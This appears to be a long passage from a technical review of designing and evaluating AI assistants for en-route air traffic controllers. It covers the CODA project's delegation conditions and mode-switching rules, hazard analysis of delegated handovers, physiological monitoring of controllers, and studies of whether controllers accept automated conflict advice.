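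One controller proposed taking direct control of all the incoming aircraft. Another objected that this would be "a mad scramble". They considered asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre in advance, but a busy controller would be unable to keep up with the messages. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would leave others coming up behind under different rules. A general warning would be little help because nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually one of them asked whether they had to do anything.

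The group never agreed on when to intervene, how many aircraft to include or how much authority to take back from the pilots. Intervening early was hard to justify, but waiting made intervention hard to carry out. If an interviewer had only asked whether controllers should step in when an aircraft loses its radio, all four would probably have said yes. The exercise revealed the dilemma, but because it had no time limit, it didn't show what controllers would do under pressure. Still, it needed only paper and a few days, and a team can run one before writing any software.

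Even descriptions of present-day work can mislead. In the same exercise, the participants disagreed about where the crew of the silent aircraft would head, although a written procedure covers radio failure. In Britain, a controller told Procter and Rouncefield that at least half of the potential conflicts flagged by one tool "were never conflicts", and that the skill was in filtering these out. The procedure is to respond to warnings, but experienced controllers have learned which ones to ignore. If an interviewer hears only answers that could have come from the manual, they should watch a shift.

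### What controllers accept and what they do

Even after controllers have used a prototype, their opinion of it can be a poor guide to how they use it. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) recorded both their opinions and their use. Six controllers from Eurocontrol's centre in Maastricht each worked the same simulated traffic, 104 flights in 95 minutes, alongside automation. They could hand any flight to the automation or take it back at any time. The automation kept its own flights apart by changing their levels, but it could not turn an aircraft or give it a shortcut. If one of its flights came into conflict with one of the controller's, the controller had to resolve it.

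As each flight approached, its colour showed whether the software suggested giving it to the human (green) or to the automation (blue). For two controllers, the suggestion depended on how much the flight had to climb or descend, and for two others, on the part of the airspace it entered first. The software suggested that the fifth controller handle every flight and that the sixth delegate every flight. None of the six controllers knew which scheme they had.

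After a short training session, the controllers had little trust in this automation. By the end they largely trusted it, and the researchers concluded that the controllers found the concept acceptable. But only one controller seriously tried to follow the suggested allocation. The controller who was supposed to keep every flight instead delegated about 80 percent of the flight time to the automation.

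The answers and the logs also differ on what to delegate. All six controllers said that complex climbing and descending flights needed manual handling. Yet when a flight had to change level by more than 2,000 feet, the automation was in charge of it for 65 to 83 percent of its time in the sector, depending on the controller. This was because controllers often took a flight for the climb itself, or to give it a shortcut, and then handed it back. Altogether they held the flights for 23 percent of the time but issued 51 percent of the instructions. Judging by the logs, it may be better to let a flight change hands partway through the sector, whereas a designer who had only the questionnaire would assign climbing flights to the human from border to border.

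There were other mismatches. Some controllers wanted flights allocated partly by their distance from the next sector, a factor none of them had used. One claimed to be comfortable just monitoring a fully automated sector, but after about an hour took back many flights to "test" the automation, which the researchers thought might be a sign of boredom. All six knew they remained responsible for the automated flights but said they paid less attention to them. One was surprised by a short-term conflict alert because the other aircraft had emerged from "a sea of blue aircraft".

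This was a small experiment with light traffic, no wind and no radio calls. The suggestions were also crude, since they did not account for how flights would affect one another, so the controllers may have shown good judgement in ignoring them. The controllers described what they had just done fairly accurately, but they were less reliable on what the rules should be. Each controller's estimate of the share of flight time they had delegated was within eight percentage points of the median.

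Researchers should therefore record what controllers do with the assistant's advice as well as how they rate it. The software should log every acceptance, rejection and takeover, and the researcher should afterwards discuss any mismatches between the log and the ratings with the controller. Otherwise a team may misread why people reject advice. In experiments on conflict advice, for example, controllers have rejected their own earlier solutions when these were presented as the machine's.

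### Requirements that nobody can test

Some concerns enter the specification as requirements that no trial could show the system to have failed. The last of the fourteen adaptation strategies that Marsman and colleagues list for CODA requires the assistant to take over tasks "in such a way that the ATCO will not over-trust" it or depend on it too much, so that controllers stay competent and current. The aim is sensible, but over-trust is an attitude in the controller's mind, and the strategy sets no limit that would separate it from justified trust. It also combines three problems that need different tests.

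| Aim | A version that a team could test |
|---|---|
| No over-trust | The assistant prepares a wrong frequency in a small, unannounced share of handovers. Controllers correct at least 90 percent of these errors before the instruction reaches the pilot. |
| No over-dependence | The assistant shuts down without warning in heavy traffic. Within 60 seconds the controller has identified every task it was handling, and then completes them on time with no loss of separation. |
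| Competent and current controllers | After three months of regular use, controllers work a session without the assistant. Their scores on the unit's usual competence check are no more than an agreed margin below their earlier ones. |

The numbers here are illustrations, and operational experts would have to set the real ones. The first test measures how much controllers rely on the assistant, while their attitude towards it would be measured with questionnaires. A controller could pass this test by checking everything the assistant does, so it needs to be paired with a limit on the time spent checking.

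The sampling formula also shows how large the first test must be. If controllers caught 90 percent of the errors, they would catch 29 in a row only 5 percent of the time. Catching all 29 planted errors is therefore good evidence that they catch more than 90 percent, provided the catches are independent. The team should spread the errors over many controllers and keep them rare, because people who have just found one will look harder for the next. It also has to test the system it specified, not the simpler version that projects sometimes take to the simulator.

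*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, 2025) shows how easily a system can pass a vague requirement. Kirwan, who works at Eurocontrol, asked the teams behind three AI prototypes, two for cockpits and one for a control tower, whether users trusted the AI without over-trusting it. The recorded answer was yes, because the pilots and controllers knew the systems were prototypes. Nobody had taught them to recognise a malfunction. That reason for caution disappears once a system is certified and in daily use.

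CODA's thirteenth strategy is closer to being testable. The assistant must not take on so much that the controller could not safely take over every task if it failed, and researchers can check this by making the assistant fail. Veyrié and colleagues ask for similar precision about delegation, with testable criteria for which tasks can be delegated and explicit rules for recovery when something goes wrong.

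### Competing interests

Controllers may welcome an assistant because it lightens their work, while their employer buys it to handle more traffic. De Rooij and colleagues describe this possibility for ARGOS, Eurocontrol's prototype, which would handle routine flights itself. The time saved could allow the same staff to run larger or busier sectors, and in the long term one controller might work with a computer where two people work now. A controller who approves of the assistant in a quiet simulator has not agreed to these changes. If the interviewer doesn't say how the saved time will be used, controllers and their employer can each assume it will be used the way they hope.

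Airlines want short routes and few delays. During the emergency that Dekker and Woods staged, a controller proposed keeping the incoming aircraft five miles apart, and someone objected that this might be twice the distance needed. Suppliers want a product they can sell to many centres, but the controllers at each centre want one that fits their own airspace. Regulators want evidence, which takes the supplier time to produce.

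Controllers' interests conflict with almost everyone else's over legal responsibility. Kirwan points out that a person who follows faulty AI advice may have to explain to a court why they missed the fault. If they reject the advice and an accident follows, the court will ask why. Kirwan thinks this could be a "deal-breaker" for unions and professional associations. Systems that read the body's signals also raise a worry, because a record of stress or fatigue could affect someone's medical fitness to hold a licence. Kirwan raises this for pilots, but controllers need a medical certificate too, and CODA uses such signals.

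A project team can deal with some of these conflicts by holding separate sessions for controllers and their managers, and by recording who would be worse off under each requirement. It can also address contested points in the specification, for instance by stating that the sector's traffic limit stays the same during the first year, or that managers have no access to data on individual controllers. A long list of requirements with no recorded disagreement suggests that somebody was missing or didn't speak up.

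Interviews usually leave out passengers. CODA's external advisers included regulators and controllers' associations but nobody who spoke for travellers. Other people then have to guess what passengers think. In an interview for *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (Zhang, Liu and Hußmann, 2021), one pilot was sure that an aircraft could fly passengers without anyone in the cockpit, and equally sure that passengers would not board it.

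### A premise that nobody questions

Zhang and colleagues suspected that research on AI in aviation was starting too late in the design process. Much of it studies how a system should explain itself or cooperate with its user, after the designers have decided what the system will be. Zhang's team interviewed four experienced pilots for about 90 minutes each. Three were test pilots who had flown fighters, and the fourth was a former airline pilot. The questions covered how crews work together, the automation the pilots already used, and their attitudes to AI.

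The pilots wanted explanations, especially when the system's advice differed from what they expected. But they talked much more about situations too complex for the AI to handle, where it would add to their work when they had the least time. One said that if an experimental assistant had been a human co-pilot, "I basically would throw him out my flight deck." Another recalled engineers who wanted to stop an aircraft from entering forbidden airspace. The pilot told them that the system could give a warning but must never prevent entry, because the mission might be inside that airspace. A better explanation of why the system had blocked entry would not have helped.

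Zhang and colleagues are confident that more interviews would have produced similar results, because all four pilots shared this main concern. That is reasonable for the concern itself, since the chance of all four raising it would be below 5 percent if fewer than 47 percent of similar pilots held it. But the four may not have raised everything important. If one in ten pilots holds a concern, there is a 66 percent chance that none of four interviewees will raise it. Interview answers may also be inaccurate. These pilots reported no difficulty in monitoring today's automation, and some were irritated by the question. The researchers treated this answer with caution because decades of experiments have found complacency in that task.

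People running an air traffic control project usually assume that controllers need the kind of assistant the project has money to build. Miller and Feigh recommend studying the future work first, including the goals and limits that will apply whatever the technology, and then choosing the technology. In an interview, this means asking what would help the unit other than the assistant, and whether a cheaper change would solve the same problem. The answers can matter only if the project is free to drop a function or stop altogether.

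### What controllers know that designers do not

Interviews are still needed. The sampling calculation shows that a hazard may exist even if no interviewee mentions it, but a single credible account is enough to show that one does. Controllers can supply such accounts because they know the exceptions in their own airspace. In the Maastricht experiment, one controller kept a slow, low-flying Beluga cargo aircraft under manual control throughout the sector. A simple rule would have classed the flight as routine because it needed no change of level. The controller was thinking of traffic in the airspace just below, which another unit controls and which the simulation did not include.

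Controllers also know when an ordinary task is unsafe to delegate. Veyrié and colleagues give the examples of a handover whose terms are still being discussed with the next sector, and a pair of aircraft that the controller expects to interact shortly but that no software would yet classify as a conflict. The controller's plan exists only in their head, so a designer can learn about it only by asking.

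Veyrié and colleagues describe the CODA workshops as a source of requirements and design improvements, and leave effects on workload, awareness and performance to simulator trials. Marsman and colleagues also call for tests in a realistic setting. It is fair to criticise the small samples when somebody cites the workshops as proof that CODA is safe or acceptable, but the CODA researchers did not claim that.

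### Hazard analysis of a delegated handover

Interviewees mention the hazards that come to mind, so a team can check for others with a hazard analysis, going through the possibilities in order, including those nobody has experienced. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a method from the chemical industry, the team applies guide words such as "no", "late" or "reverse" to each step of an operation. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, the team starts from the losses to avoid and examines who or what controls the process. Kirwan considers STPA the more formal method and HAZOP the more agile.

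For example, a controller might delegate a flight's handover to an assistant, which sends the pilot a data-link message near the sector border to contact the next sector. The loss to avoid is a collision. One hazard that could lead to it is that an aircraft needs an instruction but the controller who has to give it cannot reach the pilot. STPA examines four ways in which a control action, here the message to change frequency, can be unsafe.

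| Unsafe action | What could happen | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not send the message | The aircraft crosses the border on the old frequency, out of the next controller's reach | Alert the controller if the message has not gone out by a set time before the border |
| It sends the message when it should not | The flight still needs a climb or turn to avoid other traffic, but the pilot has left the frequency | Block the handover while the flight has an unresolved conflict or an outstanding instruction |
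| It sends the message too early | The next sector has not yet accepted a changed level | Require acceptance of the current level before sending |
| It stops too soon | The assistant closes the task once the message has gone, but the pilot never calls the next sector | Keep the task open until the next sector confirms contact, and otherwise return it to the controller with an alert |

The team then works out how each unsafe action could come about. The assistant might send the message too soon because the controller intends to give one more instruction but has not entered it anywhere. Blocking handovers during known conflicts would not prevent this, since the software would detect no conflict. The controller therefore needs a display of the assistant's next few handovers and a quick way to hold one. The controller might also take the task back just as the message goes out. Each may then leave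 the pilot's reply to the other, so the design must always give the task one owner and make clear who it is.

The table prompts the team to ask about early handovers, and controllers can explain why one might happen. Kirwan's requirements accordingly include checking whether users take part in the hazard analysis. The teams for all three prototypes held HAZOPs with pilots or controllers who had already used the AI in simulation and so did not have to imagine it.

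STPA doesn't estimate how often a scenario will occur, and a team using it can overlook causes they don't understand. Kirwan says we still don't know when a particular type of AI is likely to fail in a particular operation, or how people and AI fail together. The term "complacency" covers many different failures, and nobody can yet predict from a design when people will become complacent. Kirwan suggests running simulations for months so that habits have time to form.

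### Eurocontrol's requirement set

Kirwan's questions to the three teams came from a set of 165 human-factors requirements developed in HAIKU, an EU research project on AI in aviation. The requirements combine seventy years of research on people and machines with existing aviation standards, and 51 of them overlap with EASA's guidance. They cover eight areas: human-centred design, roles and responsibilities, sense-making, communication, teamwork, errors and failures, training, and the organisation's readiness. Sense-making, the largest area, concerns whether people can tell what is happening, and what the AI is doing and why.

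Each requirement takes the form of a question. The design team answers yes, no, not applicable or still to be decided, and gives its reasons. Many of the questions concern situations that a controller might not think to bring up in an interview:

- If the AI hands back control unexpectedly, does the person have enough information to take over safely?
- Can users check the true state of the system on displays that do not depend on the AI?
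- Have users seen the AI give wrong advice during training?
- Will there be logs that show what happened after a failure?

Kirwan applied the set between December 2023 and January 2025, typically spending a full day with each team. The review of one cockpit assistant, which directs a pilot's attention after a sudden shock such as a lightning strike, raised 27 issues for redesign or further testing. These included how to show whether the AI was on, and whether its prompts might interfere with other alarms in an emergency. The teams found the exercise useful.

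A fixed list of questions depends less than an interview on who happens to take part, but it covers only what its author knew to ask. The people who answer also built the system, so a "yes" is only as credible as the evidence given for it. For instance, the answer about involving users cited simulations and stated how many pilots took part, which is much stronger support than the answer about over-trust had.

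Teams using the question set can also put off awkward subjects. Those working on early prototypes left most of the questions on training and organisational readiness unanswered because their designs were not developed enough. Kirwan still advises looking at staffing early, since it can stop a project that has passed every other test.

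## Deciding which tasks the assistant may take

A hazard analysis like the one for the handover starts from a task that the team already plans to delegate. The delegation boundary is the rule for which tasks may be delegated. To set it, designers must decide which tasks the assistant may ever take, who starts the transfer, and what must happen in the sector, or to the controller, before the software offers help. CODA's published rules cover all three decisions in enough detail for an outsider to check them.

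### Five conditions for a task

Veyrié and colleagues divide en-route control into preventing collisions, which always stays with the controller, and keeping traffic orderly, parts of which the assistant may take. A task is eligible only if it meets five conditions at once:

- It does not directly create, change or replace a clearance that keeps aircraft apart or is otherwise critical to safety.
- It has no direct and immediate effect on separation.
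- Its duration and consequences are limited.
- The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
- Nothing in the local traffic, coordination or radio exchange makes the delegation ambiguous.

The conditions apply to a task in its setting, so the same instruction can fall on either side of the boundary.

| Task | CODA may help when | The controller keeps it when |
|---|---|---|
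| Speed change | It smooths the flow of traffic | It keeps aircraft apart or manages a queue |
| Direct route | It shortens the flight and is free of conflicts | It solves or avoids a conflict |
| New transponder code | The change is routine | The situation is abnormal or critical to safety |
| Standard arrival route | It follows the normal flow | The arrival order is unstable, or the route helps to resolve a conflict |
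| Preparing a handover | The two sectors agree on the terms | The sectors are still negotiating, or the terms are unusual |

Two aircraft are on the same route at the same level, and the one behind is flying 20 knots faster. If they are 12 nautical miles apart, the gap will take 21 minutes to shrink to the 5-mile minimum, and telling the second aircraft to slow down early only makes the flow smoother. If they are 6 miles apart, the gap will reach the minimum in 3 minutes, and the same instruction prevents a loss of separation.

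A practical test is whether aircraft would lose separation within a set time if nobody carried out the task. If they would, the task stays with the controller. Software can work this out from positions and speeds, but the test fails when the reason for an instruction lies in the controller's plan. For example, a controller may slow one aircraft to make room for another that is still in a different sector, and the software would classify this as an ordinary flow adjustment. The fifth condition is meant to exclude such cases, but the software cannot check it without access to the plan.

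Conflict detection is off limits for CODA, even though controllers already have software for it. A warning from a conflict probe may raise CODA's estimate of how complex the traffic is, or stop CODA from taking an otherwise routine task. Any flight in a suspected conflict stays entirely with the controller. The written rules are also stricter than the workshop discussion, because they bar CODA from holding clearances no matter how few aircraft are involved. This makes CODA slightly less helpful, but the rule is easy to check. The line between smoothing a flow and managing a queue is less clear, and local experts would have to define it for each sector.

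When CODA takes a task in the prototype, the task's card moves to CODA's side of the screen and CODA keeps track of it. CODA has no authority to issue clearances for separation or to communicate freely with pilots. For some tasks, it only provides a reminder or a prepared instruction. If the controller still has to speak the instruction, CODA saves only the effort of remembering it, which limits how much work the controller can save by handing over tasks.

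### Who may do what in each mode

CODA has three modes, which differ in who takes the initiative.

| | Manual | Proactive-Light | Proactive-Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What CODA does | Monitors and informs | Recommends taking a task | Starts taking a task and notifies the controller |
| What the controller does | Allocates every task | Approves or rejects the proposal | May veto it, or reclaim the task until execution starts |
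| If the controller does not respond | The task stays with the controller | The task stays with the controller | The task passes to CODA |

Veyrié and colleagues chose three modes as a compromise. With more modes, controllers might lose track of which one was active, and two modes would not distinguish between recommending a task and starting to take it. Even in Proactive-Strong, CODA may take only tasks that meet the five conditions, not the whole sector.

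The last row of the table matters most in heavy traffic, when controllers are least likely to respond. A controller who misses a proposal in Proactive-Light gets no help, while one who misses a notification in Proactive-Strong gets help without knowing it and may later repeat the task or assume it still needs doing.

### How CODA chooses a mode

CODA uses three indices to select the mode. T describes traffic and its complexity, for example the number of aircraft and how many are about to enter the sector. L describes the load of routine tasks and interactions. M describes the controller's mental state, which other software estimates from bodily signals and behaviour. A high M means the controller has little spare capacity. Each index has one value for the present and another for the near future, and each value is low (1), medium (2) or high (3).

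For each index X, CODA combines the current value X_c and the predicted value X_p into a score:

S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p

The weights w_c and w_p are not negative and add up to 1. A larger w_p makes CODA act earlier but also makes it depend more on its predictions. The highest of the three scores then becomes the overall need for support:

S = max(S_T, S_L, S_M)

The estimate of M comes with a confidence value. If that value is below a set minimum, or there is no estimate, CODA ignores M and uses only the higher of S_T and S_L. The mode then changes according to four rules.

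| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Manual to Light | S stays at or above the upper Light threshold for a minimum time |
| Light to Strong | S stays at or above the upper Strong threshold for a minimum time, and M is reliable |
| Strong to Light | S stays at or below the lower Strong threshold for a minimum time, or M is not reliable |
| Light to Manual | S stays at or below the lower Light threshold for a minimum time, or M is not reliable |

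Veyrié and colleagues leave the weights, thresholds and times to be calibrated later, so the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for the present and 0.6 for the prediction, and the upper thresholds are 1.8 for Light and 2.5 for Strong. Suppose also that traffic is medium and about to become high, the task load is steady at medium, and the controller's need for support is low but rising.

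| Index | Now | Predicted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (T) | 2 | 3 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6 |
| Task load (L) | 2 | 2 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.0 |
| Mental state (M) | 1 | 2 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6 |

S is 2.6, which is above both thresholds. If M is reliable and S stays above them long enough, CODA moves from Manual to Light and then to Strong. If M is unreliable, S is still 2.6 because it is based on traffic, but CODA can go no further than Light.

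The separate lower thresholds keep the mode from switching rapidly back and forth. When the predicted peak arrives, traffic might be high now and medium in the forecast, which gives a score of 2.4. With a single threshold of 2.5, CODA could step down from Strong just as the peak began. With a lower Strong threshold of 2.1, it stays in Strong until traffic is medium both now and in the forecast, which gives a score of 2.0. The minimum times also prevent rapid switching, and CODA waits at least as long before reducing its help as before increasing it.

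### Where the rule and the explanation disagree

The published formulas do not always match the accompanying text. Veyrié and colleagues write that M can support a move to a stronger mode when traffic or task load also shows demand. But because S is the maximum, M can trigger Strong by itself. For example, S is 3.0 when M is high in both columns and traffic and task load are low in both. This could happen with a tired controller in an almost empty sector, where taking away the remaining routine work might make it harder to stay alert.

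The confidence condition has a related weakness, because it tests whether the estimate of M is reliable, not whether it shows any strain. In the worked example, the score for M is only 1.6, too low to justify even Light, but a reliable M allows Strong. A controller whose sensors reliably show that they are coping therefore gets the most assertive mode. Yet Veyrié and colleagues describe a typical move to Strong as one where traffic and task load are high and the controller has little capacity in reserve.

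The rules also differ from the text on what happens when M is lost. According to the text, CODA may stay in Light or return to Manual, depending on the safety policy, but the list of transitions sends it from Light to Manual in every case. Taken literally, the list would make CODA switch back and forth between the two modes, because the step from Manual to Light does not require M. With S at 2.6 and a failed sensor, CODA would wait out the minimum time, enter Light, return immediately to Manual and repeat the cycle.

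Each of the six values has three levels, so there are 3^6 = 729 combinations, few enough to check them all. With the illustrative numbers, and assuming that each combination lasts long enough and M is reliable, 386 of them (53 percent) lead to Strong, 316 to Light and 27 to Manual. These are not forecasts of how often each mode would occur, because the combinations are not equally likely in real traffic. In 96 of the 386 that lead to Strong, the score for M is below the Light threshold, and in 18 others M is the only index that reaches it.

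A small change would bring the rule closer to the text. Strong would require a score of at least 2.5 for traffic or task load and a reliable score of at least 1.8 for M. This would cut the number of combinations leading to Strong from 386 to 192, and the worked example would end in Light. If the reliable M score were lost, Strong would end but Light would not. If M alone is high, a break or a second controller may be a better remedy than delegating tasks. CORDIS's *COntroller adaptive Digital Assistant* mentions that the assistant could also ask for the sector to be split.

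The specification also has to cover what happens to tasks that CODA already holds when the mode drops. Otherwise, if a sensor slips during a traffic peak, CODA could return several of them to the controller when they are busiest.

### The decision tree and the 215 judgements

Few controllers could memorise what happens in 729 combinations, so Veyrié and colleagues also condensed them into a decision tree, a flowchart of short questions such as whether predicted traffic is high. The tree uses the six values and ends in one of three recommendations: increase automation, decrease it or leave it unchanged. They limited each path to four questions, so no path uses more than four of the six values. If each question has two answers, the tree has at most 16 end points.

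Engineers can read such a tree, remove a dangerous branch and use a path as an explanation, for example "increase automation because traffic is high". But the threshold rule selects the mode during operation, so if the explanation comes from the tree, the controller may read that traffic caused a change when the rule was responding to M. The team can find such cases by running the tree and the rule on all 729 combinations and listing every one where they disagree.

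The designers used the 215 questionnaire judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers to check their assumptions. If most respondents left automation unchanged where the rule increased it, the designers would have a reason to reconsider the threshold and, if they changed it, a record of why.

The judgements cannot show that the rule is safe or acceptable to controllers. Even if each had concerned a different combination, they would have covered only 29 percent of the 729 combinations. Students' answers are also weaker evidence than those of controllers who have worked a busy sector, and a majority among the students could hide agreement among the experts. Finally, nobody answering a questionnaire had to cope with the change of mode while talking to pilots.

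### The simpler rule in the simulator

CODA's final simulator trial did not fully apply this rule. The CODA project's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) explains that extracting live data made the simulator unstable, so the project kept its own software separate. The controller's actions were recorded with a tablet app, and a "simple algorithm" decided when to offer help. CODA proposed handing over whole flights rather than single tasks, two to five minutes before the flights entered the sector. A second controller at another console acted as the AI.

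*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes two levels of autonomy in this version. At the low level, the controller had to approve each proposal. At the high level, the system automatically assigned selected flights to the AI, and the controller could take them back. These levels resemble Light and Strong, but they apply to flights.

Delegating whole flights divides the work by aircraft instead of by task. Controllers may find it easier to remember which aircraft are theirs than which tasks on each aircraft are. But somebody has to keep each aircraft apart from others throughout the sector, so a whole flight cannot meet the first of the five conditions if the AI takes over that duty. Bonelli's example of a suitable flight is one that crosses the sector without interacting with other traffic. However, a flight with no interactions when it enters the sector may have one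 ten minutes later, when another aircraft has to avoid a storm. The rule for flights therefore needs a way to withdraw a flight's eligibility while it is in the sector.

The forecast of task load was also simpler than planned. The CODA project's *ATCO Tasks prediction model* (2024) describes a fallback method that is less ambitious but easier to explain, and says this choice might affect which adaptation strategy the project could build. A trial of this version can show how controllers respond to offers to take over flights, but it does not test the five conditions or the threshold rule.

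### Other ways to decide when to help

Researchers call automation adaptive when the system changes the division of work, and adaptable when the person does. CODA combines the two. Other projects have tried different triggers for changing the division.

Brain activity can be used to trigger automation. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical signals from the scalp, and software estimates mental workload from them. Aricò and colleagues used such an estimate to trigger automation in a realistic air traffic control setting in 2016, and Di Flumeri and colleagues used EEG in 2019 to keep controllers from falling out of the loop. Marsman and colleagues cite both as evidence that adaptive automation can reduce workload and keep controllers engaged.

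An assistant can also help by giving the controller more work. The MINIMA project's *State of the Art Report* set out a plan to track controllers' attention in a highly automated arrival system and activate tasks according to their state, so a drowsy controller might be given a task. CODA's formula doesn't allow for this, since a higher M can only favour more delegation.

In *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) at Delft University of Technology used controllers' decisions, instead of signals from the body, to trigger support. They point out that most workload triggers act only after workload has risen. Controllers under pressure sometimes solve one conflict in a way that creates another, which adds to their work a few minutes later. The researchers called such decisions "self-complicating" and used them as an early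 warning.

After every instruction, the software counted the pairs of aircraft that would come within 5 nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. If the number had gone up, it compared the result with four alternatives: turning either aircraft in the original conflict left or right. It recorded a self-complicating decision only if the best alternative would have left fewer such pairs. After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the experimental condition, the system began to issue advisories on resolving conflicts. The participant had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one before the system carried it out, and the support switched off after 30 seconds.

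Eighteen students and staff members, none professional controllers, each worked the same 15-minute scenario once under every condition and once without advisories. The researchers excluded two participants for poor performance. All aircraft flew at one level, participants could only change headings, and the simulation ran at double speed. With the most sensitive trigger, the support was active 24 percent of the time. In that condition, participants received fewer short-term conflict alerts than in any other and gave fewer heading instructions than without support.

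Their workload ratings did not fall significantly. With the more sensitive triggers, mental demand was slightly lower and effort and frustration were higher, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Participants accepted about 85 percent of the advisories and complained that the other advisories disrupted their plans. Some had knowingly put two aircraft on conflicting courses because they meant to turn one again later. The software treated each instruction as final and counted the temporary conflict as a mistake. Nevertheless, the experiment's only loss of separation came after a participant had rejected an advisory.

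IJtsma and colleagues conclude that adaptive decision support is problematic unless software gets better at inferring what people intend. They expect the problem to be worse with professionals, whose plans are more elaborate. They suggest letting controllers choose the level of support, or helping them take in information while leaving every decision to them. Their suggestions are a reasonable inference from the complaints, but no condition let participants choose the level of support, so the experiment does not show that choosing would have worked better.

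The best argument for letting controllers allocate the work is that they know their own plans. In the Maastricht experiment, they largely ignored the software's suggested allocation and handed flights back and forth as it suited them. The drawback is that allocating work adds to the controller's tasks. The controller has to notice the coming peak, decide what to hand over and enter the decision before becoming too busy to do so.

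These findings suggest using different triggers for different kinds of work. For a new transponder code, a badly timed offer takes the controller a glance and a click to deal with, so the software can reasonably offer help unprompted. For a turn or a level change, a badly timed offer may disrupt a plan that covers several aircraft, so the controller should ask for help. Controllers could also set limits before a busy period, for instance by excluding one flight or ruling out Strong, and let the software make proposals within them.

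### Should the assistant monitor the controller's mental state?

Monitoring controllers could help because traffic data don't show how much work a controller can handle at a given moment. Twelve aircraft may be easy for a rested controller and too many for the same person at the end of a night shift. Overloaded controllers may also fail to ask for help, since asking takes attention and they may not notice that their performance is slipping. A reliable measurement of workload and fatigue could trigger an earlier transfer to the automation, or warn that a controller is too tired to take a sector back.

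CODA's trial platform measured brain activity with an eight-electrode headset, and pulse and skin conductance with a second device. The project calibrated the equipment to each controller with data from an earlier exercise. Once a minute, the software reported levels of workload, stress, mental fatigue and vigilance. CODA's rule needs a single M, so somebody has to decide how to combine the four levels. High vigilance is a good sign and high fatigue is a bad one, but stress can be either, as former controllers pointed out when they reviewed the early design.

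The signals are ambiguous. Veyrié and colleagues warn that many things besides mental state affect them, that studies disagree about some effects and that other effects appear only after a delay. IJtsma and colleagues add that physiological measures cannot separate the sources of workload, such as the demands of the traffic and frustration with the software. An assistant that interrupts too often could therefore raise the workload reading and trigger more interruptions.

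M may also add less new information about the controller than its name suggests. The platform predicted the controller's future state from the list of flights and the time, using parameters fitted to earlier measurements, so predicted M largely restates predicted traffic. With a weight of 0.6 on the prediction, more than half of a score meant to describe the individual controller would come from a source that the traffic index already covers. In the trial, predictions were less accurate for stress and vigilance than for workload and fatigue. Before requiring sensors, a team should show that measured M improves the timing of help compared with traffic and task load alone.

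CODA also raises a privacy question, because SESAR 3 JU lists among the project's starting assumptions that real-time assessment of controllers' mental states "is allowed". In the European Union, whether it is allowed depends on the purpose and the safeguards. Data protection law sets stricter conditions for information about health, and employers can rarely rely on their employees' consent because employees may not feel free to refuse. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical and safety purposes. Its preamble excludes fatigue from the Act's definition of emotion. It is less clear whether stress is covered, and a provider that wants to measure it would probably have to rely on the safety exception.

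Controllers in the workshops accepted a plain fatigue warning and even suggested alerting the supervisor to overload. But such an alert would identify a struggling controller to someone with authority over rosters. If alerts later influence shift assignments or medical checks, controllers have a reason to avoid the headset or distrust it. The provider can reduce this risk by processing the signals at the workstation, deleting them after the shift and sending the supervisor only a request for relief. Before the first trial, it should also agree with staff representatives on who may see which data after an incident.

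Such an agreement also has to cover controllers who decline to wear the headset. Under CODA's rule, they can never receive help in Proactive-Strong. That is a minor loss if Proactive-Strong is an occasional extra. But if the provider raises a sector's aircraft limit on the assumption that Proactive-Strong will be available, a controller without a headset can no longer work that sector at its new limit, so wearing one is not really voluntary.

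## Designing advice that controllers will use

CODA leaves every conflict to the controller, but the goal of other projects is software that proposes solutions. An advisory that the controller rejects is worse than none, because the controller has taken time to compare it with the traffic and still has to solve the conflict. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to raise the share of advisories that controllers accept. That share is easy to count, but it also rises when controllers accept advisories without checking them.

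Controllers may reject sound advice because they would have solved the problem differently. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn use the term "strategic conformance" for the fit between a machine's solution and the controller's own way of working. Much of the evidence on it comes from MUFASA and MAHALO, two European projects they worked on.

### MUFASA: the controller's own solution in disguise

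Earlier projects tried to write software that resolves conflicts the way people do, but they could never guarantee that it matched a particular controller. MUFASA avoided this problem by taking the "machine's" advice from recordings of the controllers themselves instead of from such software (Westin, 2017, *Strategic Conformance*).

1. In the first week, sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland each worked sixteen two-minute scenarios by hand. There were really only four scenarios, each shown in four orientations with renamed exit points, so each controller solved the same conflict four times without knowing it.
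2. Over the next two weeks, the researchers turned the recorded solutions into advisories. Half of a controller's advisories came from their own solutions. The other half came from a colleague who had solved the same conflict in a different way that also worked, for example by turning the other aircraft.
3. In the fourth week, the controllers returned and worked the traffic with what the researchers told them was an automated aid. Each advisory appeared with a beep, and the controller had fifteen seconds to accept or reject it.

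In some runs an unanswered advisory lapsed, and in others the system carried it out. Which rule applied made no detectable difference, because controllers nearly always answered in time.

Controllers had a display called the Solution Space Diagram throughout. It draws a ring around the selected aircraft and colours the headings that would lead to a loss of separation. Borst, Westin and Hilburn, in *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation*, describe the geometry behind it. Suppose two aircraft are a distance d apart, and θ is the angle between the line joining them and the direction in which one is moving relative to the other. If they are closing and neither manoeuvres, the smallest distance between them will be

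d_min = d × sin θ

This stays above 5 nautical miles only if θ is more than 9.6 degrees when the aircraft are 30 miles apart, and more than 30 degrees when they are 10 miles apart. The coloured part of the ring therefore grows as the aircraft get closer.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average agreement, in standard deviations | +0.23 | −0.23 |
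| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

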